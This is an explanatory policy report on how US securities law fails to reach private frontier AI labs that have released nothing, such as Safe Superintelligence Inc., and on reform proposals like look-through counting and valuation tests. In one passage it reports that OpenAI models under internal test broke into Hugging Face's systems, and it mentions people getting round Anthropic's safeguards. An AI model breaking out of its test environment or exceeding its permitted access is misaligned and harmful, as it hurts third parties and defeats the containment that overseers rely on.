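# How to extend transparency obligations to private frontier AI labs that have released nothing

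## Why a private lab with no product can avoid most disclosure

A transparency obligation is a legal duty to give a regulator, investors or the public information that a company might otherwise keep to itself. AI companies have several such duties, and most of them begin when a company offers its shares to the public or releases a model to customers. A few AI labs have raised billions of dollars without doing either. Lawmakers who want to know what those labs are building need to tie the duty to some other event or measurable fact.

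A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A private company has no publicly traded shares and files no periodic reports with the securities regulator, which in the United States is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A private company can be very large or famous.

### Two meanings of "going public"

"Going public" can mean that a company has listed its shares on an exchange or that outsiders can now use an AI model. Either can happen without the other. OpenAI sold a chatbot to millions of people for years while its shares were privately held, and a listed company can run a model internally for months before any customer sees it.

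A company that lists its shares on a stock exchange must publish its accounts and main risks on a fixed schedule, because small investors cannot demand this information themselves. In the United States, the main documents are an annual report, Form 10-K, and a quarterly one, Form 10-Q. A fund that puts half a billion dollars into a private company can demand the information it wants before it signs, and promise to keep it confidential. US law mostly leaves such investors to protect themselves, although a company with enough shareholders can fall under the reporting rules without listing.

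Releasing a product creates a different set of duties, owed mostly to its users. Consumer protection law, privacy law and product liability all require a consumer, or at least someone the product has affected. Newer AI statutes also tie some duties to release. California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new model, though some of the law's other duties don't depend on deployment. Release also exposes a model to people with no obligations to the developer, such as academics who test it and journalists who try to break it.

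Governments have also intervened by controlling who can use a model and when. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited a preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess the model's capabilities, then released it to the public on July 9, 2026. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities. A lab that gives nobody access to its models doesn't create this kind of occasion for officials to intervene.

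Securities law protects the people who buy a lab's shares, and release-based law mainly protects the people who use its models. Both leave out those who are neither investors nor users, such as a neighbour of the data center, a company whose network the model might attack, or a government that wants to know how fast the technology is moving.

### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

The clearest real case is Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, founded in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI planned from the beginning to stay out of the market. Its founding statement describes "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI system far more capable than people, and presents the absence of product cycles as an advantage. SSI said it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and that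 its business model would shield both from "short-term commercial pressures".

Investors have backed this approach with billions of dollars. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) lists three funding rounds: $1 billion in September 2024 at a $5 billion valuation, $2 billion in April 2025 at a $32 billion valuation, and $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026. The valuation rose more than sixfold in about seven months, while SSI sold and published nothing. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company in June 2025. SSI declined, Gross left for Meta, and Sutskever became chief executive.

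The three rounds add up to about $8 billion, but that total is uncertain. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives "more than $7 billion", and FutureSearch warns of company profiles elsewhere with totals from $3 billion to an invented $14.1 billion, one of which also includes made-up revenue. The largest round has the least official figure, because Nvidia did not disclose what it paid and the $5 billion comes from a Bloomberg report that Verdict relayed. The deal came with no new valuation, so the $32 billion that people still quote dates from April 2025. If the company were listed, a reader could settle questions like these from its filings.

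According to the joint announcement of the Nvidia deal (NVIDIA, 2026), SSI will increase its computing power by an order of magnitude with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems. SSI's post on X, quoted in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026), gives a period of 12 months, which would run to July 2027. Sutskever explained that the company now has "research that is worthy of scaling up". Neither the announcement nor the post gives SSI's starting computing power, so outsiders can't work out from them how much it will have after the increase. FutureSearch's median forecast is that SSI will have 0.29 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2028, but that is an outside estimate.

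The same announcement ends with standard legal text that refers readers to Nvidia's 10-K and 10-Q reports, which Nvidia has to file because it is a listed company. SSI files nothing comparable, so readers can look up only Nvidia's side of the deal. SSI gave Nvidia a private look at its research before Nvidia invested, which shows that SSI makes exceptions to its secrecy for those with something to offer.

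In late August 2026, Gavin Baker, the founder of Atreides, a fund that has invested in SSI, said that the company would launch its first model within days. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported the claim and cited unnamed experts who thought the model could update its own weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) while reading a document. If true, that would matter to a safety regulator, because a model that keeps learning may come to differ from the version that was tested. SSI did not confirm the rumor, and no release had come to light by early December.

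FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 from 38% to 8%. It gives a 42% chance that the company will show the public nothing through 2028, which makes this the most likely single outcome. The 8% estimate is based largely on SSI's long silence, and the main reason it is not lower is that Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in July 2026 that even a company aiming straight for superintelligence would release its work gradually. A rule that applies only after SSI releases something may therefore not take effect for years.

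### Other labs in a similar position

SSI is the extreme case, with about 50 employees and more than two years of silence. Another such lab is Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, started in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. By early December it had closed a first round of $1.2 billion without disclosing a valuation, according to EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026). It had a founding team of 43 and had begun showing early results to a small group of companies. More than 200 individuals invested alongside the venture funds, so it already has more owners, and more varied ones, than the usual startup.

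Ineffable Intelligence, a British company led by former Google DeepMind researcher David Silver, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, about five months after its incorporation. Fortune (2026) calls this Europe's largest seed investment ever. Fortune could report when the company was formed, who set it up and when Silver joined the board because Britain's company register, Companies House, publishes such facts even for private companies. This provides modest transparency without a stock listing or a product release, but the register covers the company's legal existence and directors and does not cover its models.

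### Why outsiders might want information before a release

Internal use means that a company runs a model it built, for instance to do research, without offering it to outsiders. A lab trains a model, runs many copies of it on its own computers, and has them write code, plan experiments and read the results. The lab uses what they find to build the next model, which can then do more of the same work. Discovery Loop, for example, says its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) run experiments, study the results and apply them to the company's own models and infrastructure. It counts more than 5,000 such loops so far. That count doesn't measure how much each loop achieved, but it does show why the number of employees is a poor measure of how much research a lab can do.

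A model in internal use can be as capable as any on the market. Thieves can steal its weights, and it can act beyond the lab if the computers it runs on have an outside connection. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No customer was involved. The intrusion drew political attention, and in August *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add provisions on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal AI law.

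The incident is only partial evidence about labs like SSI, because OpenAI is a big company with products on the market and its tests may involve stronger models than a small lab has. A small lab would also have fewer people watching when something went wrong. But the incident does show that a model without users can harm people outside the lab, and a disclosure duty that began on release day would have come too late for Hugging Face.

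If a lab's internal models speed up its research, its capabilities could also, over time, move far ahead of anything the public has seen. FutureSearch expects SSI to reach a frontier-class model around April 2031 without having shown the public anything, and thinks the world would find out through leaks and expert assessment. Leaks are a bad way for a government to find out because they arrive late and are hard to check.

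### The case for leaving such labs alone

There is a reasonable argument against requiring these labs to disclose more. A company of 50 researchers with no users cannot mislead customers or give strangers bad medical advice, and outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot access. Its ideas are nearly all it owns, and publishing them would give them to rivals, some of whom may be less careful. Forcing a cautious lab to reveal its methods could therefore worsen a race between labs. Compliance also burdens a small company more, since one full-time compliance officer would be 2% of a 50-person workforce. Another argument comes from SSI's founding statement, in which the company proposes to keep safety ahead of capabilities by staying free from outside pressure.

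The argument about users applies to misuse by customers, but not to theft or an accident during a test. The argument about secrecy is strong against publication but much weaker against a confidential report to a regulator, particularly from a company that has already opened its research to a supplier. Outsiders have only SSI's word that it is free from pressure, and Globes reports an estimate that some of SSI's investors are pressing for progress toward a product.

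The harder objection is that SSI may not be dangerous yet. FutureSearch forecasts that it is more than four years from a frontier-class model, in which case it is not strictly a frontier lab, whatever its valuation. This may well be right, but outsiders cannot check because SSI does not disclose what its models can do. A rule therefore cannot just apply to "dangerous labs". It needs a coverage test, a measurable condition such as revenue, spending or computing power that determines which companies it binds. A good test would also exempt the many small AI companies that are in fact not dangerous yet.

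### The example lab

SSI is a poor test case for a draft rule because it is so secretive that too many of its figures are missing or second-hand. An invented company with fixed figures, called the example lab here, works better, and it resembles SSI closely enough to be realistic.

| | Safe Superintelligence Inc. | The example lab |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | about 50 | 60 |
| Investors | several venture funds, Nvidia, Alphabet and others; full list not public | 25 funds |
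| Money raised | about $8 billion, partly from press reports | $10 billion |
| Valuation | $32 billion (April 2025) | $32 billion |
| Revenue | none | none |
| Computing | amount not public; tenfold growth planned by July 2027 | about $2 billion a year |
| Models | none released | one, trained with 3×10^26 operations, in internal use only |

The example lab spends about $33 million per employee on computing each year. If computing were its only cost, the money it has raised would last five years without any customers, so it has no commercial reason to release anything soon.

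Training a model consists of simple arithmetic operations, and their total number roughly indicates the model's scale. Under a compute threshold, a law covers a developer if that total exceeds a set number. The example lab's model took 3×10^26 operations to train, three times a threshold of 10^26. A test based on revenue or a large number of employees would miss the company.

Securities law counts a company's holders of record, the people or entities listed on its books as owning its securities. A fund counts as one holder, however many people have put money into it. Thousands of pensioners and university endowments may have a stake in the example lab through the 25 funds that invested in it, but the lab's books list only those funds and any employees who hold shares.

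## What US securities law already requires of a private lab

Unless an exemption applies, US securities law requires a company that sells shares to register the sale with the SEC and publish a prospectus, a long document on its business, finances and risks. The example lab has never registered a sale, because each of its funding rounds qualified for an exemption. Exempt companies still have some duties, the first of which applies when they raise money.

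### Raising money under Regulation D

Regulation D is a set of SEC rules for selling shares privately, and Rule 506(b) is the one that suits a large lab. According to the SEC's *Private Placements* (2024), a company using this rule can raise unlimited money from any number of accredited investors, the institutions and individuals whom the SEC treats as able to look after themselves, mostly because of their wealth or income. The company cannot advertise the offering, and it can admit at most 35 investors who are not accredited. It must give those investors financial statements and other disclosure documents, but it doesn't have to prepare any particular document for accredited investors.

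The company must also file Form D, a short notice of the sale. It is due within 15 days after the first investor makes a binding commitment, and the SEC posts it on EDGAR, its public database (SEC, 2026). On the 2013 edition of *Form D*, the SEC estimates that the notice takes four hours to complete.

Form D has 16 items. The company gives its name, address and year of incorporation, and names its executive officers, directors and promoters. It ticks a box for its industry and another for its revenue range, or ticks "Decline to Disclose" instead of a range. The company states which exemption it is using, what kind of security it is selling, how much money it is seeking, how much it has raised so far and how many investors have invested. It also lists anyone who earned a commission on the sale.

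If the example lab filled in the form after a funding round, a reader would learn who runs the company, how much it raised in that round and from how many investors. Under industry, the lab would probably tick "Other Technology", since there is no box for AI. Under revenue, it could tick "No Revenues" or decline to answer. The form has no space for investors' names or the company's valuation, and no items on computing power, models or safety.

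The "Use of Proceeds" item covers only money that goes to the executives, directors and promoters named earlier on the form. The example lab's $2 billion a year for computing goes to suppliers, so it would not appear. If the item required a lab to explain how it would use all of a $10 billion raise, the lab would have to mention computing.

The notice also goes out of date. A company files a notice for each offering and amends it every year while the offering continues. But the SEC's *Filing and Amending a Form D Notice* (2017) lists changes that need no amendment by themselves, including changes in revenue, the amount sold and the total number of investors. After the offering ends, the company doesn't have to update the notice.

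On the filing's signature page, a company also promises to give the SEC, on written request, the information it gave to prospective investors. If the example lab showed its funds a presentation about its model, the SEC could ask for a copy. State regulators have less access because federal law stops them from routinely demanding such material for Rule 506 offerings, leaving them mainly with the power to investigate fraud. Even the SEC can obtain only what the lab chose to show investors, which may include nothing on safety.

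A lab that wants more secrecy can avoid filing Form D. Carta's *Regulation D* describes companies in "stealth mode" that rely directly on Section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act, the general exemption for private sales that underlies Rule 506(b), and make the necessary state filings instead. This is riskier because no rule defines the exact limits of Section 4(a)(2), and one unsuitable buyer can make the whole offering illegal. The risk is probably small for a lab whose investors are 25 professional funds.

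Even under Regulation D, filing Form D has not been a condition of the exemption since 1989. A company that fails to file keeps its exemption for that sale, although a court order over the failure can bar it from using Regulation D again. The SEC's *Electronic Filing and Revision of Form D* (2008) describes the form's original purpose as data collection, which helps explain why the form requires so little information and why the penalty is mild. A lawmaker could add a question about training compute to Form D, but would also need to stop labs from avoiding the form by relying on Section 4(a)(2), and to make filing compulsory in practice.

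### Paying employees in shares

AI labs commonly pay staff partly in shares or options, which are also securities. Rule 701 exempts them from registration when a private company issues them under a written compensation plan. According to the SEC's *Employee Benefit Plans* (2024), a company that sells more than $10 million of securities this way within 12 months must give the recipients financial and other information.

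DLA Piper's *SEC issues new and revised guidance related to Rule 701* (2026) lists the required disclosures: a copy of the plan and a summary of its terms, the risks of investing in the company, and financial statements that follow recognised accounting standards. A company that fails to provide these in time loses the Rule 701 exemption for every award it made in the relevant 12-month period.

The example lab would almost certainly cross the $10 million threshold, which is about $167,000 for each of its 60 employees and only about 0.03% of its $32 billion valuation. However, the way the SEC counts awards affects the timing. An option counts at its exercise price, the fixed price at which the employee can buy the share, and the company doesn't owe the documents until a reasonable time before the employee exercises it. For a restricted stock unit, a promise to deliver a share if certain conditions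 are met, the company must provide the documents before the grant.

These documents contain far more than Form D. The financial statements would show roughly how fast the lab is spending its money, and a careful description of the investment risks might mention theft of the model's weights, since the model is most of what investors are paying for. But the documents go to employees as investors, and Rule 701 does not require the company to publish them or send them to a safety regulator. The lab could also sell shares to its accredited employees under Rule 506(b), which does not require it to give them any specific documents.

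Rule 701 weakens one objection to broader disclosure, that a private lab has no accounts fit for outsiders. A lab that gives its staff enough stock to trigger the rule's disclosure requirements already has to prepare such accounts, so requiring it to report its annual spending on computing would add little accounting work.

### Fraud rules and the Theranos case

The fraud rules apply to whatever a lab tells investors beyond the documents that Form D and Rule 701 require. The main one, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, covers the purchase or sale of any security, including shares in a private company. It forbids false statements about material facts, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would consider important, and half-truths, which mislead by leaving something out. Prosecutors can add criminal charges such as wire fraud.

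Theranos, which never listed its shares, is the best-known private company to face such charges. It said it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. In March 2018 the SEC charged the company, its founder Elizabeth Holmes and its former president Ramesh Balwani with raising more than $700 million through fraud. Theranos had told investors its 2014 revenue would exceed $100 million, but it was little more than $100,000. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors and acquitted her of defrauding patients. A second jury convicted Balwani on both sets of charges later that year.

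So private status is no defence against fraud charges, but Theranos operated for years before it faced any. Holmes founded the company in 2003, and the Wall Street Journal published its first investigation in October 2015, when investors valued Theranos at about $9 billion. Theranos published no accounts, so outsiders could not check its revenue claim. It did have patients, and doctors who saw results that made no sense. The example lab has no customers who might notice a problem, so its own employees are the most likely witnesses. The SEC's whistleblower rules cover them even at a private company.

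Fraud law also has little effect on a lab that says nothing. If the example lab falsely tells its 25 funds that its model runs only on computers with no outside connection, and the funds would have cared that this was false, the lab may have committed fraud. If it never mentions the subject, it has probably broken no securities law, since the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements. A lab's lawyers may well advise it, then, to say as little about safety as its investors will accept.

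### Section 12(g) and the number of shareholders

Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 is the one rule that can force a company into full public reporting even if it never lists its shares. The test works as follows:

1. On the last day of its fiscal year, the company checks whether its total assets exceed $10 million.
2. It counts the holders of record for each class of its shares, such as its common stock. It can leave out people who received their shares under an employee compensation plan in an exempt offering.
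3. It checks whether any class has at least 2,000 holders of record, or at least 500 who are not accredited investors.
4. If a class reaches either number and the company also passes the asset test, it must register that class with the SEC within 120 days after the end of the fiscal year.

The SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024) describes what a company must do once it is required to register. The company files a registration statement similar to the one for a public offering, then annual and quarterly reports. It must also report certain events, often within four business days. One such event is signing a material agreement, which for a lab might include a large computing contract, and the company must publish a copy. All of these filings become public as soon as the company submits them.

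The result depends heavily on who counts as a holder. The rule that counts a fund as one holder also applies to "street name" shares, which a broker holds for its clients, according to Carta's *Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act* (2023). But if a company knows that investors are using a fund mainly to get around Section 12(g), it has to count the people behind the fund. An ordinary venture fund that invests in many companies doesn't raise this problem.

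Congress originally wrote Section 12(g) for companies whose shares traded over the counter, outside the stock exchanges, rather than for large private startups, according to Carta, which sells services to private companies and opposes tighter limits. The SEC says the old statutory test was 500 holders of record and more than $1 million in assets. Employees who owned shares counted towards the 500, so a company that paid its staff in stock could reach the limit by hiring. Carta says the old limit essentially forced companies such as Google and Facebook to go public.

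In April 2012 the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act raised the limit to 2,000 holders, or 500 who are not accredited investors, and stopped counting holders who received their shares as employee compensation. K&L Gates' *SEC Evaluates Changes to its Investor Counting Rules* describes the aim as wider access to private markets. Companies could then stay private much longer, because hiring no longer moved them towards the limit.

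The example lab has 25 funds, all accredited. If each of its 60 employees also owns shares, the count comes out like this:

| | Rule before April 2012 | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Funds | 25 | 25 |
| Employees with shares | 60 | 0 (excluded) |
| Total holders of record | 85 | 25 |
| Limit | 500 | 2,000 |
| Percentage of the limit | 17% | 1.25% |
| Holders who are not accredited | no separate limit | 0, against a limit of 500 |

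The lab has a thousand times the assets the test requires, but it is far below the holder limit under either version, so repealing the JOBS Act change would not bring it into public reporting. Under the old rule, it would have needed another 415 shareholders, and a company of 60 people would take years to hire that many. Under the current rule, it could pay any number of employees in stock without reaching the limit.

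Discovery Loop comes closer, with more than 200 individual investors and a founding team of 43. If they all hold shares in their own names, the lab would have been about halfway to the old limit. The current rule excludes the team's compensation shares, and the investors alone amount to only a little over a tenth of the 2,000 limit.

Section 12(g) measures how widely a company's shares are held, which is a poor guide to how much money it has. The example lab raised an average of $400 million from each fund. At that average, it could raise almost $800 billion before it had 2,000 holders. The largest private labs are also the most likely to attract investors who can each invest very large sums, so a higher valuation does not necessarily bring a company closer to the limit. Proposals to count the people behind each fund, or to add a test based on size, are meant to address this problem.

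### Who sees each document

Of all these documents, the example lab would publish only Form D, and it could avoid even that.

| Document | Does the example lab owe it? | Who sees it | Does it cover safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form D | yes, if it uses Regulation D | anyone, on EDGAR | no |
| Material for investors | only what the funds negotiate | the funds; the SEC on request if the lab filed Form D | only if the funds ask or the lab volunteers it |
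| Rule 701 documents | yes, above $10 million of stock in 12 months | employees who receive the stock | only as a risk to the investment |
| Registration statement and regular reports | no, too few holders | anyone, on EDGAR | only where it is material to investors |

Even full public reporting would cover safety only indirectly. A listed AI company has to describe risks that could reduce the value of its shares, and a dangerous model could do that. But the company might leave out, for example, the results of a test for biological weapons knowledge if it judged them unimportant to investors.

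### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

The SEC has been easing many of its rules since early 2025, and some of the changes affect private companies. In March 2025 its staff issued new interpretations of Regulation D that make it somewhat easier to raise money privately. Pear (2025) welcomed their flexibility about when a company may approach investors. The interpretations are staff views without the force of law, so they cannot change the items on Form D.

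The March 2026 guidance on Rule 701 changes little for labs. It mostly updated older answers to match the $10 million threshold, which the SEC had raised from $5 million in July 2018, according to Wilson Sonsini. A new answer clarifies that a company owes the documents only for the 12-month period in which it passes the threshold. This helps a company whose awards vary from year to year more than a lab that passes $10 million every year.

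Two SEC proposals from May 2026 would reduce public companies' obligations. One would let them report twice a year instead of quarterly, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting*. The other would let more companies use a shorter form to sell shares publicly, according to *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform* by Juarez, Pinedo and colleagues. Neither would affect the example lab while it stays private. But if lawmakers brought private labs into the public reporting system, the first proposal could let them report less often.

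On September 30, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed rules that would make it easier for ordinary people to invest in private markets through regulated funds. It also asked for comment on letting individuals qualify as accredited investors by passing an exam or holding certain professional credentials. Both changes could widen the gap between the number of people with money in a lab and the number counted under Section 12(g). A fund with 50,000 small savers would normally still count as one holder, and a newly accredited investor would no longer count towards the limit of 500.

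Another item on the SEC's agenda could directly affect Regulation D. Lynn (2026), in *Back to School Edition*, listed a plan to update "exempt offering pathways" among the proposals the agency expected to issue by October 2026. Lynn thought the plan might create new exemptions or revisit the conditions of existing ones. Anyone drafting a rule that relies on Form D should check the plan's status, since a new exemption might not require the form.

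## Proposals to make large private companies disclose more

The SEC is easing its rules for private companies, but legislators, academics and some former SEC commissioners have argued for years that the largest of them should disclose more. Most of their proposals predate the AI boom and concern "unicorns", private startups worth more than $1 billion. The proposals are meant to inform investors, so a lab could be subject to one and still publish little about its models.

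### Counting the investors behind each fund

Section 12(g) counts a venture fund as one holder of record. In October 2021 Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, called for companies to "look through" some holders of record and count the investors behind them. She meant brokers' accounts and possibly partnerships and special purpose vehicles (entities that exist only to hold an investment).

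Whether this would apply to the example lab depends on how many investors its funds have. The lab has 25 funds, which would need an average of 80 investors each to reach the current limit of 2,000. Many venture funds keep to 100 investors or fewer, because having more can bring them under the rules for investment companies. If each fund had 50 investors, the count would be 1,250 and the lab would stay private. If each had 100, the count would be 2,500 and the lab would have to register.

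The count also depends on how many layers of ownership the SEC looks through. A pension scheme that invests in a venture fund could count as one investor or as tens of thousands of pensioners, and counting the pensioners would put a lab over the limit with just one such scheme. A lab could also choose backers that keep it under the limit. A sovereign wealth fund belongs to one government, so it might count as one investor. Lee's examples also did not include the shareholders of a listed company that invests directly, as Nvidia did in SSI.

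Lee called the SEC's authority to make this change "clear", and the law professor George Georgiev thought it "beyond question". Platt (2022), in *Legal Guardrails for a Unicorn Crackdown*, disagrees. The Exchange Act lets the SEC define "held of record" as it sees fit to serve the public or protect investors, and adds "in order to prevent circumvention" of Section 12(g). The phrase about the public and investors appears more than 80 times in the Act, but only this provision mentions circumvention, so Platt infers that Congress meant the extra words as a limit. On this reading, the SEC can look through an arrangement that a company uses mainly to evade the rule, as its own regulation has allowed since 1965, but not through every ordinary venture fund.

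Platt also argues that Congress's choice of "of record" in Section 12(g) looks deliberate, because other parts of the Act refer to "beneficial" owners, the people who ultimately own the shares. Platt adds that while Congress was debating the JOBS Act in 2011 and 2012, Democrats tried four times to have the SEC count beneficial owners, and failed each time.

The history is less one-sided than that total suggests. David Schweikert, the Republican whose rival amendment passed, admitted during the debate that he thought the SEC already had the power. Legislators may also reject an amendment because they dislike the policy, whether or not they think the agency already has the authority.

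Since Platt wrote, the Supreme Court has held in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) that courts must interpret statutes without deferring to an agency's reading. This helps Platt's side, because the SEC could no longer win just by showing that its reading was reasonable. But the Court also accepted that Congress can expressly give an agency the power to define a term, as Section 12(g) does. A judge would still have to decide how far the words about circumvention limit that power.

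The SEC never got far enough to face a lawsuit. Lee left in 2022, and Caroline Crenshaw, another Democratic commissioner, asked academics for their views on the idea without endorsing it. Congress could settle whether the SEC has the authority by writing the look-through into the statute.

### Reversing the JOBS Act changes

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) calls on Congress to undo the 2012 changes so that large AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have to report.

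Restoring the old law would not cover the example lab, which has 85 holders under the old way of counting, below the limit of 500. Strauss and colleagues say the 2012 loosening included the rule that counts a special purpose vehicle as one shareholder, but the practice is older. Representative Mike Capuano complained about it in 2011, and Congress declined to change it. Restoring the old law would bring back the lower limit but still count each vehicle as one shareholder.

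The old limit would work much better combined with a look-through. The lab's 60 employees would count towards the 500, so its 25 funds would need about 18 investors each to supply the other 440. An ordinary venture fund could easily have that many. But a lab owned only by three sovereign wealth funds and 60 employees would have 63 holders with or without a look-through, so no reform based on counting holders would cover it.

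Anthropic has since gone public without any change in the law. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, in what *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) calls the largest initial public offering (IPO) in history. The proposal now matters most for labs that do not want to go public.

### A tiered Regulation D

In January 2023 Crenshaw suggested a separate set of duties for large private companies. The SEC would attach conditions to Regulation D rather than count a company's owners. A unicorn that used Regulation D to sell shares would have to disclose audited financial statements and an independent report on its internal controls over financial reporting, at the time of the sale and on an "ongoing" basis afterwards.

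With a $32 billion valuation, the example lab would fall in the upper tier no matter how few owners it had. It could still try to avoid the duty by leaving Regulation D and relying on Section 4(a)(2) alone. The lab has also raised enough to pay for five years of computing, so if the duty began with its next sale of shares, it might not have to disclose anything until the early 2030s.

The ongoing duty is meant to keep information coming between funding rounds, but it is also the part most open to legal challenge. Platt argues in *(More) Legal Guardrails for a Unicorn Crackdown* that the SEC probably cannot impose continuing duties on a private company unless they relate to a particular offering or transaction. If so, the SEC could demand accounts each time a lab raised money but nothing in between. Platt also argues that the SEC cannot make the disclosures for a private offering depend on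 the company's size. If that is right, it would have to demand the same accounts from every small startup, which would be hard to defend politically.

The SEC never formally proposed Crenshaw's plan. A statute could avoid both legal problems and extend the same conditions to sales under Section 4(a)(2).

### A test based on valuation

In September 2022 Senator Jack Reed introduced S. 4857, the Private Markets Transparency and Accountability Act, with fellow Democrats Catherine Cortez Masto and Elizabeth Warren. Reed had argued in 2012 for counting beneficial owners, but the new bill left the holder count unchanged and added two other routes into public reporting. Flook's *Senate Bill Would Force Large Private Companies to Register with SEC* describes both. A private company would have to register if its valuation passed $700 million, excluding shares owned by its affiliates, or if it had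 more than $5 billion in revenue and at least 5,000 employees.

The example lab, with no revenue and 60 employees, meets no part of the second test, but it would almost certainly meet the first. Affiliates are people and companies with a degree of control over the lab, typically its executives, directors and largest shareholders. They would have to own about 98% of the lab for the remaining shares to be worth less than $700 million. Two funds that had each invested the average $400 million and had no such control would together hold more than that, provided their shares had not lost much value.

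The bill gave a company 18 months to register after the end of the fiscal year in which it met the test, so a company that met it at the start of its fiscal year would have two and a half years. SSI reached a $5 billion valuation in September 2024. If its fiscal year follows the calendar and its outside investors held enough of the shares, it would have had to register by the end of June 2026, just before the Nvidia deal. By then its valuation had risen to $32 billion, so a rule for AI labs would need a much shorter deadline.

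A valuation test is also hard to apply in practice because a private company has no daily share price. Its valuation comes from its last funding round, and it can delay setting a new valuation. SSI took Nvidia's money without announcing a new one. A young lab could raise its first billion through convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares at a price not yet set. The law would need a default method, such as an independent appraisal or a test based on the total raised.

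A company's valuation reflects what investors hope to earn, which is only loosely related to how dangerous its models are. In September 2022 the data firm PitchBook counted 653 private US companies worth at least $1 billion, and only a handful were training frontier models. A $1 billion threshold therefore suits a general reform of securities law, but a lawmaker who cares only about AI would do better to combine valuation with a test of computing power or spending.

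Renee Jones, a law professor who later ran the SEC division that oversees company disclosure, suggested a test in 2017. It would cover companies worth more than $35 million with over 100 beneficial owners, unless they strictly limited the resale of their shares. The example lab probably has more than 100 beneficial owners through the funds that invest in it, but it could exempt itself by banning resale.

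The bill did not become law. Of the proposals here, only its valuation test would bring the example lab into full public reporting regardless of the lab's number of owners or its next funding round.

| Proposal | Trigger | The example lab's position | Would it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-through with the current limit | 2,000 investors, counted through funds | 25 funds | only if they average 80 investors each |
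| Reversing the JOBS Act changes | 500 holders of record | 85 holders | no |
| Both together | 500 investors, counted through funds | 60 employees and 25 funds | yes, if the funds average 18 investors each |
| Tiered Regulation D | a large company raises money under Regulation D | $32 billion valuation | yes, from its next such round |
| S. 4857, valuation | more than $700 million, excluding affiliates' shares | $32 billion valuation | almost certainly |
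| S. 4857, revenue and staff | more than $5 billion in revenue and at least 5,000 employees | no revenue, 60 employees | no |

### The cost of disclosure

Business groups oppose all of these changes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Preserving and Promoting the Private Company Ecosystem* argues against them at length, though it relies more on assertion than data. It argues that private companies can plan for the long term because they have no quarterly targets to meet, and that they can spend money on research that would otherwise go to compliance. It also argues that their investors already receive offering documents and can inspect company records before they buy, and that requiring a company to reveal its research progress in SEC filings would help its competitors, who read them too.

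The first argument resembles SSI's reason for having no products. But a company can register under Section 12(g) without listing, and an unlisted company has no daily share price to defend. The compliance cost looks modest for the example lab. Even if reporting cost $20 million a year, that would be 1% of the lab's spending on computing, though the work would also distract some of its 60 employees. Private access for investors doesn't help anyone else the lab's models might harm.

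The argument about rivals is more serious, and there is evidence for it. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (2019), by Matthias Breuer, Christian Leuz and Steven Vanhaverbeke, studied European rules that make private companies publish their accounts once they pass certain size thresholds. It also studied Germany, where most private companies ignored the duty to publish until the government began enforcing it in 2007. The paper found that forced publication discouraged companies from innovating. Other companies learned something from the published accounts, but not enough to make up for the loss, and innovation became concentrated in a few large firms.

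Most of the companies in that study were very different from a frontier lab. The example lab's accounts would show how much it spends and how long its money will last, but not how it trains its model. A competitor could still use them, for instance to estimate the size of the next training run from a large computing contract. The finding about concentration is also a problem for anyone who wants more than two or three companies to be able to build advanced AI, and it is a good reason to set the threshold high enough to exempt small labs.

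The harm in the study comes from publication, so a confidential filing should avoid most of it. Securities regulators already keep some filings confidential for a time. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, and the public version appeared on October 26. SEC staff could read Anthropic's account of its business almost five months before its competitors could. A law for private labs could keep the most sensitive parts of a filing confidential for longer, or permanently.

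The Chamber also objects that the SEC was never meant to be the "omnibus regulator of American business". This objection has some force when the purpose is AI safety, because SEC staff know how to review accounts but have no particular expertise in judging whether a model is dangerous.

### What Anthropic's filing revealed about safety

Anthropic's listing shows how much investor disclosure can reveal about safety when a company takes the subject seriously. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public, is roughly 300 pages long. About 90 of those pages describe risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic told investors that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already got around them. It also said that its most capable models had shown abilities that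 could meaningfully help someone trying to build chemical or biological weapons.

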